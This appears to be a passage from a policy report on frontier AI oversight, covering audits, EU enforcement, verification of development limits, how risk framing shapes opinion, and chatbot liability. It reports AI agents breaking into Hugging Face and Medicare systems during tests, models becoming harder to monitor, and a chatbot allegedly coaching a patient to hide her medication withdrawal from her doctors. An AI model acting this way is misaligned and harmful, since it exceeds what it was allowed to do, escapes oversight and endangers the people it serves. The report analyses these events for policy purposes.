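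Wang and colleagues recommend that, about six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they did about each item. The signatories of the White House Accord could do this with little effort. Their milestones run to the end of January 2027, so a report in spring 2027 could name each auditor and describe what changed because of its work.

### What outside testers and auditors can see

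An outsider can examine a frontier developer at several levels. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) separates checks on the model, on the system around it and on the company's governance. If testers ask a model for help with a nerve agent and it gives useful instructions, they have found a dangerous ability. To learn whether the public product's filters would block the request, or whether managers ignored an earlier warning, they would need access to the filters and to internal documents.

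Nobody today has a legal right to all of this and uses it regularly. Britain's AI Security Institute can test models in depth, but only if the company agrees. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will see unredacted documents but will not have to test anything. American federal reviews can last up to 30 days before a release, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The government does not have to disclose how it assesses the models, so allies would have to take its word for a favourable result.

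De Mooy accepts that some test methods have to stay secret but suggests publishing the threshold that triggers a review. American export controls on encryption took this approach. The published rules specified which key lengths needed a licence, while officials kept their own methods classified. An equivalent rule for AI might require a review when a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without help.

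Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's would see much more. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives that would place such evaluators in frontier laboratories. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, objects that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Her group also worries that companies could capture the process and use it to keep out competitors.

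Bogen is right that a finding changes nothing unless someone has to act on it. Evaluators inside a company are still worth having before anyone is required to act on their findings, since they could report incidents that officials would otherwise never learn about. But if the developer pays the evaluators and can dismiss them, those who expect another contract have a reason to be lenient.

### Joint tests by government institutes

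The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the main forum in which government institutes compare methods. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members have run several joint exercises:

| Exercise | Models | What the institutes tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024: the United States, Britain and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta | Academic knowledge, several languages, and whether the model invents facts that are missing from a text |
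| Early 2025: a larger group led by Singapore | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Whether safeguards work in ten languages |
| Mid-2025: a larger group, with Singapore and Britain leading parts of the work | Models acting as agents | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity |

In the second exercise, the institutes learned that people still need to check the grades a model gives another model's answers. In the third, they focused on methodological problems and did not try to rate the models, so the exercises give no overall figure for how often two institutes reach the same result.

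A difference between two institutes' results would be hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts each made. If each gives a model 100 hacking tasks and they record 60 and 52 successes, the 8-point gap is about what chance would produce, since the standard error of the difference is 7 percentage points. With 1,000 tasks each, the standard error falls to about 2 points, and the same gap would probably mean the institutes did something differently.

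The weights of the models in the first two exercises were public, so the institutes did not need the developers' permission to test them. The exercises were useful practice for mutual recognition and for the common framework promised in Paris. But they are weak evidence that ten governments could agree on their findings about a dangerous unreleased model in the few weeks before its launch if the developer disputed the result.

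### The EU's powers and their first use

Only the EU has all four steps in one law. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, as set out in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Officials would normally move through these powers in order:

1. They send the developer a formal request for information.
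2. If the answers are not enough, they evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it. They can ask for access to the model and even to its source code.
3. They require the developer to correct a breach or reduce a risk. The Commission can also restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
4. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules or obstructs an investigation.

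According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, a panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and can prompt an evaluation by issuing a warning. The office also takes complaints and whistleblower reports online, so it does not have to rely only on what companies choose to tell it.

The European Commission can evaluate models before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A developer might dispute that power over a model it has not yet put on the EU market, much as it could dispute the duty to report an incident during testing.

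The first requests for information went out within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

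Officials later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. Uuk reports that they asked how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. They also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. After four months, these questions were the only known enforcement against frontier developers. As of late November, the open letter's signatories were still urging the Commission to go further and use evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

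That is a reasonable start for an office that needs facts before it can prove a breach. But in July, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk management group, warned that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). She wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. The Commission also has to consider the American reaction. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump said the EU would pay "a very big price".

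### How large a penalty has to be

The maximum EU fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore be fined up to €900 million. If it would earn €300 million by releasing a model two months early, without the required evaluation, the maximum fine would deter it only if it thought the chance of receiving that fine was above one in three. Officials who rarely evaluate models could not convince it that the chance was that high.

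A $1 million fine from an American state would not change a developer's financial calculation about whether to comply, even if the fine were certain. It may still affect the company's reputation, and a court case would make documents public. South Korea's maximum fine is smaller, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing it.

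Removing a model from the market is a much stronger sanction, and only the United States has come close to using it on a frontier model. In June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic by letter to obtain a licence before providing two models to any foreign person. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traces the order to security researchers at Amazon, who reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the Treasury secretary, and the letter followed within about a day. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

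The government went almost directly from an outsider's report to the penalty, largely skipping the steps in between. Rasser proposes a review agency created by statute, with emergency remedies proportionate to the problem and, eventually, mutual recognition with allies.

The libertarian Cato Institute worries more about what the government might do with such powers. Its paper *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* finds it unclear which agency judges whether companies keep their new commitments, and finds no threshold for what counts as breaking them. Emil Michael, the vice chair of the White House task force on AI, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". An administration could use the same tools against a company whose chatbot it considered politically biased.

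Rasser and Cato disagree about how much the government should do, but a statute with a published threshold and a right of appeal would partly address both their complaints. Allies would benefit too, because their hospitals and banks could find out in advance what might cause them to lose access to an American model.

### Whether limits on development can be verified

Reporting and testing mostly concern models that already exist. Limits on development are harder to check because the work happens inside the company. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by the legal forum Just Security, that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. Their claim holds better for some limits than for others.

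| Limit | What an inspector would examine | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a compute threshold | The number of chips, their power use and records of their work | Chips at undeclared sites |
| A 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps build its successor | Logs of how staff use the model | Separating work on the successor from everyday programming |
| A limit on how well a model predicts text | The model's predictions on text that the inspector chooses | Making sure the company presents its best model |
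| A ten-year halt to training | Chip factories | Chips that companies already own |

A compute threshold is the easiest rule to verify. Ten thousand chips that can each carry out 10^15 operations a second will perform at most 8.64 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. An inspector who has counted the chips, and knows that the company has no others, can therefore rule out a training run above 10^26 operations in that time without reading any code. A company with 50,000 chips could exceed that threshold, so the inspector would also need records showing whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions.

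A company can obey the limit on training computation and still produce a much more dangerous system. For example, it can give an existing model better hacking tools and more time to work without using any more training computation. Goemans (2026), in a paper from researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that rules about models become less effective as more progress comes from improvements outside the base model.

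OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a limit closer to what a model can do. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reports that companies would agree not to cross common limits, based partly on perplexity, until researchers are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N words, it is

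(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If a model gave the four words of a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. A better model gives the right words higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower, and the rule would forbid companies to go below some level.

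An inspector could calculate a model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, in minutes. The result depends on the text and on how the software splits it into words and parts of words. Inspectors would need to test every company's model on the same secret texts, since a model predicts a passage better if the passage was in its training data. A company could also give the inspector a weaker version of its model. Pachocki has not proposed a perplexity level or a starting date, and low perplexity does not by itself make a model dangerous.

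A much more drastic proposal would control hardware instead of inspecting companies. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed that chipmakers stop producing chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing models. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, wrote in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that this could pause training for about ten years. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors would have few factories to watch. But training chips already in data centres would keep working for years, and somebody would have to track them. The pause would also go far beyond any duties an allied government has proposed.

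Martin and Kelly's claim therefore holds well for large training runs if inspectors know where the chips are. It is less certain to hold for the waiting period that Amodei wants. A yearly audit could miss a team that used a new model to work on its successor for two weeks. An embedded evaluator who could read the logs and talk to the engineers would have a fair chance of noticing. Governments that want to limit the pace of development will first have to insist on that kind of access.

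The participating governments will also need more inspectors. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing body, at least $84 million a year, about eight times its present budget. IFP also wants Congress to speed up work on verification technology.

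## How the description of AI risks affects opinion and policy

Inspectors need money and legal powers that only legislatures can give them. Many campaigners believe legislators will act once they and their voters can picture the danger. The warning that "AI could cause a catastrophe" is harder to picture than a specific example, such as an AI agent locking a hospital's records so that a surgeon cannot check whether the patient on the table is allergic to penicillin.

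A concrete description of an AI risk could influence policy by making people think the event it describes is more likely, by making them care more about it, or by showing officials what kind of rule would prevent it. Any of these effects can occur without the others. A voter may be horrified by the description and still think the event will never happen, and a minister who believes it may not know what to put in a bill.

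### How detail raises a judged probability

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained the effect on probability in 1994 with support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind when a person reads it. The judged probability that A happens rather than B is

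s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. Naming the parts of an event usually increases its support, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked.

Suppose a pollster asks someone how likely an AI catastrophe is in the next ten years. If the person gives "catastrophe" a support of 2 and "no catastrophe" a support of 8, their answer is 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. If the pollster instead asks about "a cyberattack, a pathogen or some other catastrophe", the person gives the three parts supports of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. These add up to 3, so the answer rises to 3/(3 + 8), or 27%, although the person has no new evidence about AI.

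| How the pollster describes the outcomes | Support for catastrophe | Support for none | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophe" or "none" | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Catastrophe split into three parts | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Catastrophe split, and "none" split into ways that people could prevent one | 3 | 10 | 23% |

Judging the parts of a category separately can raise people's estimate of the total, and the higher estimate may be more or less accurate. Tversky and Koehler asked students what share of American deaths had natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%, closer to the true share of over 90%. For unnatural causes, splitting the category raised the total from 32% to 53%, further from the true share of under 10%.

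An advocate can therefore honestly list the ways AI might cause a disaster, especially if the audience has never considered them, but it would be misleading to treat the rise from 20% to 27% as a sign that the danger is greater. A fair advocate would also describe how people might prevent each disaster, and give any probability estimate separately from the story. Extra detail makes a scenario easier to picture but never more likely, since an attack on a hospital in Manchester cannot be more probable than an attack on a hospital anywhere.

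The examples also have to be believable. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that listing atypical examples can make people judge the whole category less likely, apparently because they focus on the examples and neglect the rest. A campaigner who illustrates loss of control with swarms of tiny robots may leave an audience less worried than before.

### One victim or a statistic

People often give more to help one identified person than to help a large group described in numbers. Psychologists call this the identifiable-victim effect, and charities rely on it when they print a hungry child's photograph and name. The effect is small on average. Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results in a 2016 meta-analysis and found a correlation of 0.05, which means that identifying a victim explained about a quarter of 1% of the variation in people's responses.

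In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and her colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or chemical weapons. Half of the stories followed a single victim, and the others gave statistics about the same problems. Every story raised concern, but those about a single victim raised it slightly more, by 0.06 on the researchers' scale (p = 0.016). Readers found these stories more vivid, which accounted for most of the difference.

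The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was also the only one set in a hypothetical future, so a story can be compelling even if the danger it describes has not happened yet. But a gain of 0.06 is too small to expect much political effect. The study measured concern immediately after reading, and most voters will see a campaign's story once, among many others.

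### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and faked pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short summaries about existential risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none.

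The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. The first results are from February or May 2024, and the second are from a larger American sample in June 2024.

| What participants rated | First result | Result in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
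| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would probably look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Only the fall of 0.42 fits the critics' worry, and it did not recur in the larger sample. Participants also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

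The experiments are good evidence that individual readers can worry about both kinds of harm, but they do not show what happens inside institutions. A parliamentary committee with time for one bill, for example, has to choose which harm to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, notes that the experiments leave open how such warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

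### Concrete messages compared with abstract ones

Campaigners have tested which messages make people want to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages on six themes and showed each participant four at a time, asking which was most and which least likely to make them sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success, and those about existential risk came last.

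Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result partly to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people know somebody who has lost a job, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Their data also fit the simpler explanation that people care more about jobs than about AI. The researchers varied both the subject and the level of detail, so they did not test whether a concrete account of loss of control does better than an abstract one. Vivid stories did not reliably help either. A one-line story about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health.

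The ranking also cannot show how many people would act on any of the messages. In the team's focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Most of the team work for groups that campaign on AI, so an independent replication would be valuable.

A better comparison for loss of control comes from focus groups that the consultancy Engagious held in July and August 2026. In the first round, Engagious argued that people should worry about future catastrophes because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, it replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes a sizable persuasive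 effect, with participants no longer dismissing the future dangers as fearmongering.

Engagious published no figures, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it dropped a claim that AI makes people stupid and added an acknowledgment that the risks sound like science fiction. Those changes may explain some of the improvement. The result is still plausible, since a real break-in is evidence that agents can escape, whereas the effect of an executive's warning depends on whether people trust the executive.

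Abstract warnings can change opinions too. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans several pages of published warnings, including one that AI may soon rival nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively, and the evidence for this change was very strong. Another 718 people read neutral articles about AI, and describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", made little or no difference. The content of a warning therefore seems to matter more than whether it uses such terms.

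The people who read the warnings also became less confident that testing can make AI safe. If that result is right, a frightening message could weaken support for independent evaluation, one of the rules its author probably wants. But the evidence for this change was weaker, because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. The later questions may have drawn more pessimistic answers even without the warnings.

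The largest recorded change in opinion followed a book talk and discussion at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unrestricted AI development rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less. The audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk and started with a median estimate of 50%, so the result is a poor guide to how the general public would react.

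### From worry to support for a rule

People who worry more about AI want safer AI, but they do not necessarily want international rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey in which people chose between hypothetical regulatory schemes that differed in their aim, in who would regulate and in whether the rules were national or international. Respondents who thought AI risky had a much stronger preference for schemes that put safety ahead of innovation. Their views on who should regulate, and at what level, differed much less from those of other respondents. Because the survey compared different people, it cannot prove what would happen if a campaign made the same people more afraid, but it suggests that fear alone will not create demand for a treaty.

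People may need to hear why one country's rule is not enough. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups feared that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would restrain China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. The Medicare incident could illustrate a similar problem for Australians, since an American company's agent got into their government's files and Australian law did not govern how the company ran its tests.

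Another obstacle is the belief that existing law is adequate. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people's support for legal requirements depended heavily on whether they thought the EU's current rules went far enough. Knowing more about AI did not directly lead to more support. An advocate who describes a model breaking into another company's servers should therefore add that the developer might not have to report the break-in to California, New York or Illinois.

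Companies can use framing as well. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's environmental impact. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. A developer's advertisements about clean energy could therefore counteract the effect of campaigners' stories on support for rules.

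American polls from autumn 2026 show broad support for rules, though the level depends on the wording. The advocacy group AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* tested several descriptions of oversight on 1,007 likely voters and found support between 59% and 78%. The least popular was national-security testing of the most capable models, which is close to what the federal government already does voluntarily. 86% said they wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, though this is probably somewhat high because people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them.

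Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 86% support for independent safety standards. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI.

The issue also divides the parties less than most. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) observe that AI has not become strongly polarising in advanced democracies. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted the off switch.

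Yet by late November Congress had still passed no law on frontier models. One explanation is that voters agree with the rules when asked but rank other problems higher. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey in which about 2,000 people in each of five countries ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. A legislator takes little risk by ignoring 80% of voters on an issue that decides few votes. A concrete story would have to make AI a higher priority for voters to change policy through public opinion, and most of the experiments did not measure that.

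### What legislators pay attention to

Researchers have studied politicians much less than the public, as *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) points out. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the best experiment on politicians, in which the researchers worked with a think tank to send emails about AI policy to more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators. Some emails included a story, some gave expert information, and others only introduced the think tank.

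The stories covered the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, and the competition between the United States and China. According to The Living Library, the researchers counted an office as engaged if somebody clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended a webinar. Compared with the plain introduction, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. If 100 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the plain introduction, about 128 would have engaged with the expert information and 134 with a story.

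LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that stories and facts engaged legislators about equally well. Legislators responded as much to an ethical argument as to an economic one, regardless of party. Engagement was higher in states with less experience of AI policy, so the effect may be smaller now that AI bills are common.

This study measured attention well, because the sample was large and the legislators' offices did not know they were in an experiment. But it is weak evidence about laws, because opening a link takes a second and commits nobody to anything, while supporting a bill takes time and may annoy a large employer. None of these studies tested whether a concrete story helps officials choose a better rule.

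### The incidents of 2026 as a test

Governments could point to three incidents as real examples. If concrete events drive policy, governments should have acted after these incidents, and their actions should differ from what they were already planning.

| Incident | What governments did afterwards | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July | Twenty states' leaders issued the Call for Control on 21 September; President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September | Illinois's legislature had passed its frontier act in May; Trump had ordered voluntary reviews in June; the EU's enforcement powers were due to begin in August |
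| An OpenAI agent reaches files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal, as the prime minister confirmed in September | Australia's government reviewed the incident | Norway and Finland were gathering support for the Call, which Australia signed |
| Attackers disrupt Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which confirmed the attack on 28 November | Andy Burnham ordered reviews and set out his plan for a Manchester Compact on 30 November | Burnham had announced in September that he wanted a global agreement; a cybersecurity bill had been before Parliament since November 2025 |

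OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents on 20 July, according to its August technical report. The texts that followed in September show some signs of the break-in's influence. The White House Accord's clause on hacking by models closely matches the July incident, and the Paris Call's promise on shutdown covers models used internally. The break-in probably had less influence on the Call for Control, since governments had been asking for testing before release since 2023.

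The break-in seems unlikely to have influenced these texts through public pressure, and more likely to have done so through officials and advisers who follow AI closely. Most participants in the August focus groups had not heard of the break-in. The share of Americans who thought AI was bad for society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But the September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about the same size, chance could explain the increase.

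Other events could also explain the timing. In September, a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning that AI might wipe out humanity, and Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. American politicians faced midterm elections on 3 November, and voters were complaining about noisy data centres. Leaders launched the Call at the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly, which takes place every September regardless of incidents such as an AI agent's escape.

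Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, the government's largest spender, pays benefits to millions of people. It detected a cyberattack on the night of Thursday, 26 November, and took services offline as a precaution, while payments continued as normal (The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026)). The following Monday, Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity suggested the attackers had used AI tools.

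Burnham's immediate response to the attack was to order an urgent investigation, an expert review of the department and a rapid check of cyber defences across government, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. These measures concern the government's own computers and require nothing of frontier developers. He could hardly have devised the Manchester Compact in four days, and he had been seeking a global agreement since September, so the attack gave him a timely example for a plan he already had.

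Burnham had other reasons to speak about AI that week. Smout and Piper of Reuters mention warnings from the Bank of England and the National Cyber Security Centre, as well as a run of technical outages that had delayed travellers. Burnham told MPs that the cyber centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*). Some of that increase may have come from organisations looking harder for signs of AI after the centre's warnings.

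Comparing countries also weakens the case that incidents drive policy. Both companies in the Hugging Face incident are based in the United States, where Congress passed nothing. None of the three incidents took place in Norway or Finland, which led the Call. The incidents probably influenced the content of texts that governments were already inclined to write, and perhaps led some governments to write them sooner. They are not good evidence that a vivid event can make a reluctant government accept binding duties.

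Relying on a recent event is also risky for advocates. By early December, investigators had not established who attacked the British department or which AI tools the attackers had used. If investigators find that people rather than AI carried out most of the attack, critics will cite the case as an example of exaggeration.

### Rules aimed at the last event

A concrete story can also lead to a rule that is too narrow. After a man tried in 2001 to blow up an airliner with explosives in his shoes, American airports began making passengers take their shoes off. Later plots involved liquid explosives and a bomb hidden in underwear, which the shoe rule did not address. Similarly, the outcry over sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok led to bans aimed at that kind of image.

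The incidents of 2026 differ enough that no single rule would address them all. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face and the Medicare portal during tests, so a duty to isolate models under test would address both cases. It would not stop criminals from using a finished model to attack a government department. Against such attacks, fixing old weaknesses may be more useful. The National Cyber Security Centre found that recent AI-assisted attacks exploited known flaws and that AI gave attackers no new abilities, although it made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

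Stories about individuals may also lead people to overlook the policy question behind them. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested personalised scenarios that showed readers how a distant policy risk might affect their own lives. In one study, on science funding, 13% of the comments about what went wrong came from people who saw the scenario as a personal predicament rather than a question of policy. Similarly, a television report about a pensioner who cannot reach the benefits office after an AI-assisted attack may make viewers angry with the office without prompting them to ask what the AI model's developer should have done.

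Rules written for an abstract catastrophe can miss real events. The American state laws set such a high threshold for a catastrophe that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face may fall below it. Legislators who knew of that case would probably have defined an incident better. Drafters can best use a concrete example by checking a rule against it, and then against cases that have not happened yet.

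A duty to report any unauthorised access by a model under test, whatever the damage, would cover both OpenAI incidents and an escape into a power company next year, but developers would report only after the access had happened. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues that a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before anyone commits an offence or has an incident to report. According to Biometric Update, he wants developers to notify a regulator confidentially and reduce the risk when a model has serious hacking abilities and attackers could foreseeably use it against exposed systems. Such a rule would base a developer's duties on what its model can do, so officials would not have to wait for another break-in.

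## Who is liable for content that AI systems generate

A duty to notify a regulator about a dangerous model, as Fusco wants, would apply before anyone is hurt. Liability normally applies afterwards, when an injured person asks a court for compensation. It needs no new regulator or treaty, and people have been suing chatbot companies under existing law since 2023. Judges have had to decide whether a company is responsible for sentences that none of its employees wrote or read.

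### What a claimant has to show

A claimant usually has to establish four things:

- The defendant broke a legal duty, for example by being careless, or supplied a defective product.
- The claimant suffered harm of a kind that the law compensates.
- The breach or defect caused that harm.
- The court has authority over the defendant, and the defendant can afford to pay.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a claim by the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer who died in February 2026. They allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her epilepsy medicine and urged her to hide the plan from her doctors. As evidence of a defect, their lawyers cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. Users cannot override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on medical advice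 has lower authority. The lawyers argue that this difference shows OpenAI knew how to build a firmer safeguard.

The parents will also have to prove that Wan reduced her medicine because of the chatbot's replies and that the reduction caused her death. Finding a defendant is easier, since OpenAI is based in San Francisco, where they sued. The allegations remain unproven.

### Whether the user, the deployer or the developer pays

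The developer is often not the only possible defendant. Another company may have deployed the model in its own product, and a user may have asked for the harmful content or passed it on.

A company that uses a chatbot to serve customers is generally liable for what the chatbot tells them. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a customer after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That chatbot predated ChatGPT, but the tribunal's reasoning does not depend on the technology. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses bear the cost when chatbots invent answers that sound like company policy.

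If a bank builds its chatbot on a developer's model and the chatbot misleads a customer, the customer will usually sue the bank. The bank may try to recover any damages from the developer, but their contract may limit the amount. Users can be liable too. A journalist who prints a chatbot's false accusation has published it himself and cannot avoid liability by blaming the software.

The companies that developed ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok also run those services, so a claimant has one obvious company to sue. Nearly all the important cases so far involve services run by their developers.

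### A false conviction under American law

Suppose a recruiter asks a developer's chatbot about Anna Keller, an accountant who is not a public figure. The chatbot replies that a court convicted her of fraud in 2019, though she has never been convicted of fraud. The recruiter withdraws a job offer worth 60,000 a year, and Keller needs six months to find a similar job, so she loses 30,000.

In the United States, Keller's lawyers would first consider Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If the recruiter had found the accusation on a web forum through a search engine, Keller could sue whoever wrote the post for defamation, but a defamation suit against the search engine would fail.

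A chatbot that makes up a conviction is different, because nobody else provided the accusation. The law professor Eugene Volokh points out in *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. On his reading, a company whose program turns harmless text into a false accusation has helped create it and gets no protection. This seems right for Keller's case. The company would have a better argument if its chatbot had accurately quoted a false statement from a real web page, since the accusation would then come from someone else.

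Even if Section 230 did not bar the claim, Keller would still have to prove fault under American law. The Supreme Court held in 1964 that a public official must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. It later extended the rule to other public figures. A private person like Keller must prove at least negligence, meaning that a reasonable publisher would have taken more care.

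The only one of these cases that a court has decided in full is Walters v. OpenAI. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, lists three independent reasons for the ruling:

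- A reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact.
- Walters had not proved negligence, let alone the actual malice that he needed to prove as a public figure.
- He had not shown any damage.

The journalist was an unusually sceptical reader. He knew that AI models make things up, had seen OpenAI's warnings and found the claim suspicious, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog. Walters also admitted that the output had not harmed him. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

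Keller's case is much stronger on both points, since the recruiter believed the chatbot and she lost a job. Negligence would be harder to prove. The Georgia court accepted an expert's evidence, quoted in Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*, that OpenAI leads the industry in trying to reduce such errors. If that is enough to avoid liability, a company can keep defaming people as long as its rivals are no better at preventing it. Keller's best answer would be to show that she reported the error and the chatbot then repeated it, because a reasonable publisher that knows about a specific false accusation would do something about it.

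### Starbuck v. Google and the effect of disclaimers

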